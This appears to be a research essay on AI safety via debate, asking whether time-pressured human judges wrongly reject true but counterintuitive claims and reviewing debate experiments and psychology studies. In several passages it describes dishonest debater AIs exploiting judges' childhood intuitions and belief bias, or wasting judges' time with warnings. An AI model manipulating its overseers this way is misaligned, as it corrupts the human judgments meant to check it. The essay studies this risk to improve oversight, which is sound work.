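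For people in general, the idea that the intuitive and scientific answers compete in parallel has the most direct support, because Feeney and Travers did not find that the intuitive answer started before the scientific one. People may still suppress the intuitive answer quickly, but a slow correction doesn't seem to be necessary. Word association alone probably explains too little of the lag, though how typical the examples are could explain more. Weak retrieval of the scientific answer may add to the lag, but it doesn't readily explain by itself why physicists hesitated longer over counterintuitive statements in physics than in biology.

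The evidence about scientists is much less direct, because these cursor and two-response experiments didn't test professional scientists. In Kelemen's study, the closest comparison, physical scientists who were hurried rejected about five-sixths as many unwarranted explanations as those who weren't.

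## What this means for people who judge AI debates against the clock

The hurried scientists in Kelemen's study had 3.2 seconds to judge each explanation. Someone judging a debate between two AI systems usually has several minutes, but may have to assess dozens of claims in that time, and some of the true ones may be hard to believe.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed these debates as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer or check by themselves. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who knows less than they do, decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, because then the best way to win is to tell the truth.

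Lying could be easier when the true answer is counterintuitive. Suppose two AI systems debate whether an iceberg or a cup of boiling coffee contains more thermal energy. The iceberg does, because it is so much bigger. The system defending the coffee only has to point out that ice is cold, and many judges will agree at once. The system defending the iceberg has to explain that temperature and thermal energy are different, and the judge has to trust that explanation over a first impression. The honest system can still win, but it needs more words and more of the judge's time.

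Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument would change the mind of a judge who already believes a debater's false opening statement. They cite mixed evidence on whether time pressure affects "belief bias", the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Two studies found an effect and one did not.

Two features of their proposal make such mistakes more harmful. They expect skilled debaters to narrow a dispute to one claim that the judge can check. That saves time, but if the judge has a mistaken intuition about that claim, that mistake decides the whole debate. They also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts so that it can judge most debates for them. If people consistently reject true answers that sound wrong, the model will probably learn to reject them too.

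### How long human judges have had

The earlier experiments with human judges used questions about science fiction stories, so that judges couldn't already know the answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges saw one written argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments. In both experiments, people wrote the arguments, and the judges could search the story for a limited time.

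Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mostly experienced student debaters and let judges question them. The judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar arrangement with language models as debaters.

Two later experiments used factual topics instead of fiction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 because many people already had strong views on the subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers.

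| Experiment | Questions | Limit | Time or length | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Fiction | 90 seconds, plus 30 to submit | Median of 57 seconds | About 70% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Fiction | 5 minutes per verdict | Medians of 73 and 56 seconds in an untimed pilot | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Fiction | None, but a small penalty for each extra round | Average of 2.7 rounds | 84% |
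| Khan and colleagues | Fiction | 900 words | Average of over 9 minutes | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | Three rounds | Average of about 11 minutes | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | Three rounds, up to 600 words | About 2.5 minutes to read | 58% |

The nine-minute figure for Khan and colleagues is the total of more than 1,000 hours divided by 6,476 verdicts. Some of those verdicts followed conversations with a single adviser rather than debates. The accuracy figures don't fairly compare time limits, because the questions, debaters and judges all differed.

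None of these experiments varied the time limit on counterintuitive science questions. Carro and colleagues came closest in subject matter, but their questions were mostly unfamiliar. People who don't know whether a laboratory in Britain set a record for fusion energy lack a fact but have no theory to overcome. Black holes were an exception, because the false side made a plausible but wrong argument that nobody could photograph one since no light escapes from it, though people don't form a theory of black holes as children.

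Carro and colleagues also left out people who finished quickly. This is a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it also removes the quick verdicts that matter most here.

In a pilot for their one-round experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed for judges who saw arguments. In the main experiment, judges who took longer on average weren't more accurate either. But a longer limit can't help judges who don't use the extra time, and half of them answered within 57 seconds when they had 90. The physicists in the brain scanner also left more than half of their time unused. For debate judges too, the moment they decide may matter more than the official limit.

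It is also uncertain whether debate is the best use of a judge's time. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Debate did better in the experiments by Michael and colleagues (84% against 74%) and by Rahman and colleagues (70% against 60%). But *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two studies with human judges, found that extra forms of help gave no overall advantage over consulting a capable model. According to the paper, no known published test had shown any such method beating that simpler approach with human judges and a modern model. The simpler approach benefits from a model that is usually right and willing to say so, whereas debate is meant to help when people can't count on that.

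### A budget for fifteen minutes

Suppose a judge has 15 minutes for a 3,000-word transcript that contains 50 claims. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes 12.5 minutes. That leaves 150 seconds for thinking, or 3 seconds per claim.

The delay that psychologists have measured is a minor problem for a debate judge. If the judge hesitated for an extra half-second on every claim, that would add 25 seconds, less than 3% of the session. Reading at 230 words a minute instead of 240 would add more, about 33 seconds. Most claims in a debate won't be counterintuitive, and if ten of them are, the delay adds 5 seconds.

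A quick wrong verdict that the judge never revisits is a bigger problem. If time pressure raised the judge's error rate on those ten claims by 14 percentage points, as it did for the scientists in Kelemen's study, the judge would get one or two more wrong. A mistake about a side issue may do no harm, but if the honest answer depends on one of those claims, a single mistake can decide the debate, and the judge may interpret the rest of the debate in light of it.

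Transcript length affects thinking time much more than the lag does. In this table, the 15 minutes, the reading speed and the rate of one claim per 60 words stay the same.

| Words | Claims | Reading time | Thinking time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 | 12.5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 1,500 | 25 | 6.25 minutes | 21 seconds |
| 900 | 15 | 3.75 minutes | 45 seconds |

Halving the transcript gives the judge seven times as long to think about each claim, because there is less to read and there are fewer claims to think about. At the same rate of claims, the judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues would have had about 20 seconds for each. Their 88% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well people would judge with 3 seconds per claim.

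These averages are based on the assumption that judges read first and think afterward, but people form opinions as they read. Judges also spend more time on some claims than on others, which is sensible if they know which claims need it. But when a false claim seems obviously true, they don't feel any need to think about it.

### Do mistakes made in seconds carry over to minutes?

The best reason for concern is that a long debate consists of many short judgments. A judge with 15 minutes may still give a particular claim only a moment, as a scientist does in a speeded experiment. The AI systems also have an incentive to exploit these quick judgments. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to learn to influence belief bias, which might mean reducing or increasing it. If appealing to judges' childhood ideas about heat or motion wins debates, a system could learn to do it without being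 taught psychology.

Michael and colleagues found some signs of this when they examined the roughly 24 mistaken verdicts in their human debates. In about seven (29%), the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, but these intuitions were about what happens in a story, not about nature. More often (38%), the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Some debates could have both problems.

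Unlike people in speeded experiments, however, debate judges can reread a claim, ask about it, change their minds and, most importantly, hear a rebuttal. In the iceberg debate, the honest system can explain why the judge's first impression is misleading. The seven-minute tutorial gave students this kind of explanation, with good results. But those students had no reason to distrust it, whereas a debate judge hears the explanation from one system while the other insists that it is wrong.

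The results from Carro and colleagues suggest that rebuttals help. In their main debate experiment, 92 people chose an answer before and after reading a debate. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 changed to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right changed to the wrong one. Still, about two-thirds of those who started out wrong stayed wrong. They had little reason to keep their first answers, since they knew little about the subject and rated their confidence at only 58 out of 100 on average.

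Strong first opinions are harder to change, as Rahman and colleagues found when they grouped judges by their confidence before the debate.

| Confidence before the debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 62% | 12% | 77% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 33% | 13% | 71% |

Based on these rates, about 57% of low-confidence answers were right before the debate, compared with 70% of high-confidence ones. So debate raised accuracy by about 20 points among unsure judges and only about 1 point among confident ones.

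Some of this difference is unsurprising, because people who are nearly guessing have more to gain from information and the low-confidence group may have been small. The comparison also doesn't show that confidence prevented people from learning, because the confident judges may have faced different claims or held stronger political views. Still, people who missed the error about Moses and the Ark were generally confident in their wrong answers. If judges are as confident in the mistaken belief that ice contains no heat, a rebuttal may change fewer minds than the average results from debate experiments suggest.

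### What a hurried judge doesn't read

Time pressure can also cause mistakes by changing what people look at. In *Time to Pay Attention?*, Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021) tracked the eyes of 40 students as they chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble worth the same on average. The students had one second to choose in some parts of the experiment and as long as they liked in others.

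The certain option was worded in terms of either keeping or losing points. Out of 60 points, for example, the student could "keep 15 points" or "lose 45 points", which amount to the same thing. With no time limit, students gambled 52% of the time when the wording was about keeping points and 64% when it was about losing them. Under time pressure, the figures were 34% and 64%, so the wording had a larger effect.

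The students' eye movements suggested that the wording had more influence under time pressure because of where they looked first and how soon they stopped looking. Hurried students chose after looking at just one option on 54% of trials, compared with 12% when they had unlimited time, and they usually chose the option they had looked at. They were also more likely to look first at the certain option when it promised points to keep. A common alternative explanation, which resembles the suppression account of scientists' mistakes, is that hurried people don't have time to correct an emotional first reaction.

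Hurried students who looked at both options tended to choose the one they looked at second. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson suggest that the students accepted the first option if it seemed good enough and otherwise moved on to the other. A debate judge might similarly read one system's opening statement, find it convincing and skim the reply.

The comparison is loose, because choosing between two charts in one second is very different from reading for 15 minutes, and the gambles had no right answer. But the debates run by Michael and colleagues show that judges sometimes stop before hearing both sides properly, even without a deadline. In 25% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge ended it immediately after changing their mind.

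The scoring system gave judges only a mild reason to stop. The penalty for another round was so small that a judge who gave the right answer a probability of 80% would have made up for it if the round raised that probability to 83%. Judges also earned an hourly wage that didn't depend on their score. If people stop too early under these conditions, a strict time limit could make the problem worse.

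A judge working against the clock may miss the rebuttal, or may read it and still trust a false intuition. Extra thinking time may help a judge who has read the rebuttal but is struggling to believe it, while one who skipped it needs a reason to go back and read it. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by tracking judges' eye movements or recording how long each part of the transcript stays on the screen.

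Doctors would be better to study than students choosing gambles, because they are professionals and diagnosing a written case can take minutes. The most useful study would compare cases where the first diagnosis that comes to mind is right with equally difficult cases where it is wrong. If a time limit reduced accuracy much more on the misleading cases, that would suggest that professionals need time to get past a tempting first answer even on longer tasks. If it reduced accuracy equally on both, that would point to a general effect of hurry. Either result would still be indirect evidence about childhood theories, since a doctor's first impression comes largely from medical training.

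### Better ways to use a judge's time

These experiments suggest several changes to how people judge debates, but each is an inference and would need testing on counterintuitive questions before anyone relied on it.

Judges could spend more time on claims that are likely to mislead them. If ten of the 50 claims in the 15-minute example carried a warning, a judge could spend 1.5 seconds on each of the other 40 and 9 seconds on each of those ten. This requires no extra time overall, but somebody has to identify which claims need a warning.

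Judges' confidence partly predicts whether their verdicts are right. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, the remaining 65% were right 94% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the less confident verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Asking judges to recheck verdicts they are unsure about would therefore catch many mistakes, but it would miss the ones they are confident about, which may include those based on a childhood theory.

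The debaters may be better at identifying counterintuitive claims. In the iceberg debate, the honest system can probably predict that the judge will think ice contains no heat, and it has good reason to warn them. The dishonest system could use warnings to waste time, so each side should get only a few. A fair test would give one group of judges these warnings and another group the same transcript and total time without them. The warnings should help most with counterintuitive claims. If they helped equally with matched intuitive claims, they would probably just be making judges more careful in general.

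Judges could also give a first verdict, see more of the debate and then give a second. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest requiring judges to wait for at least one more round after the first, or after they change their minds. This would have prevented some judges from deciding before a rebuttal, though it wouldn't necessarily have made their verdicts right.

The two-round experiment by Parrish and colleagues gives little evidence that a second verdict is enough. Judges were right 73% of the time after reading the arguments and 72% after reading the counterarguments. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, correct verdicts rose from 61% to 65% between the first and second verdicts. But they rose about as much, from 63% to 67%, among judges who saw only quotations from the story. The share of wrong verdicts stayed the same in both groups, so the gains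 came mostly from judges answering where they had previously abstained.

Extra discussion didn't help in the experiment by Carro and colleagues either. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. Extra time helps only if it brings new information or leads people to reconsider the claim that needs it.

Asking for an early verdict could even do harm, because people may defend an answer once they have given it. The two-response method also asks for an early answer, but not to improve the final one. An experiment could separate the effects of waiting and committing by comparing three groups. The first would give a verdict after the opening statements and again at the end, the second would have to read the rebuttals before giving any verdict, and the third could answer whenever they liked.

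Matching judges to the subject should also help, but probably less than one might hope. Science professors judged counterintuitive statements more accurately than other people of a similar age, so a chemist would probably judge a debate about heat better than a historian would. Yet the physicists in the scanner still misjudged about one in five counterintuitive statements in their own subject. Matching is also only a partial solution for the debates that Irving and colleagues have in mind, in which the systems know more than any available judge. Researchers could test matching by asking physicists and biologists to judge the same debates in both subjects. If it works, each group should do better in its own subject, and the benefit should be larger when the true answer is counterintuitive.

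Adding judges is less promising when they all share an intuition. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several people, and in data from Carro and colleagues, groups of three reached 65% accuracy when votes were weighted by confidence. But voting improves accuracy only when most people tend to be right. If three people judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, because the true answer sounds wrong to most people, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. For a debate about heat, a panel with one physicist whose opinion the others had to consider would do better than three people who all trust the same first impression.

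The most important experiment would vary the time limit. Judges would have either 5 or 15 minutes for debates of the same length, and the true answer would be intuitive in half the debates and counterintuitive in the other half. The two kinds would need to match in difficulty and quality of argument. Researchers should also keep quick judges in the main analysis, because excluding them could hide the effect.

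Such an experiment would be large but practical. Suppose judges are right about 75% of the time, and the shorter limit lowers accuracy by 10 points more on counterintuitive questions than on intuitive ones. If every verdict came from a different person, researchers would need about 590 verdicts for each combination of time limit and question type, or nearly 2,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Khan and colleagues collected more than twice that many verdicts.
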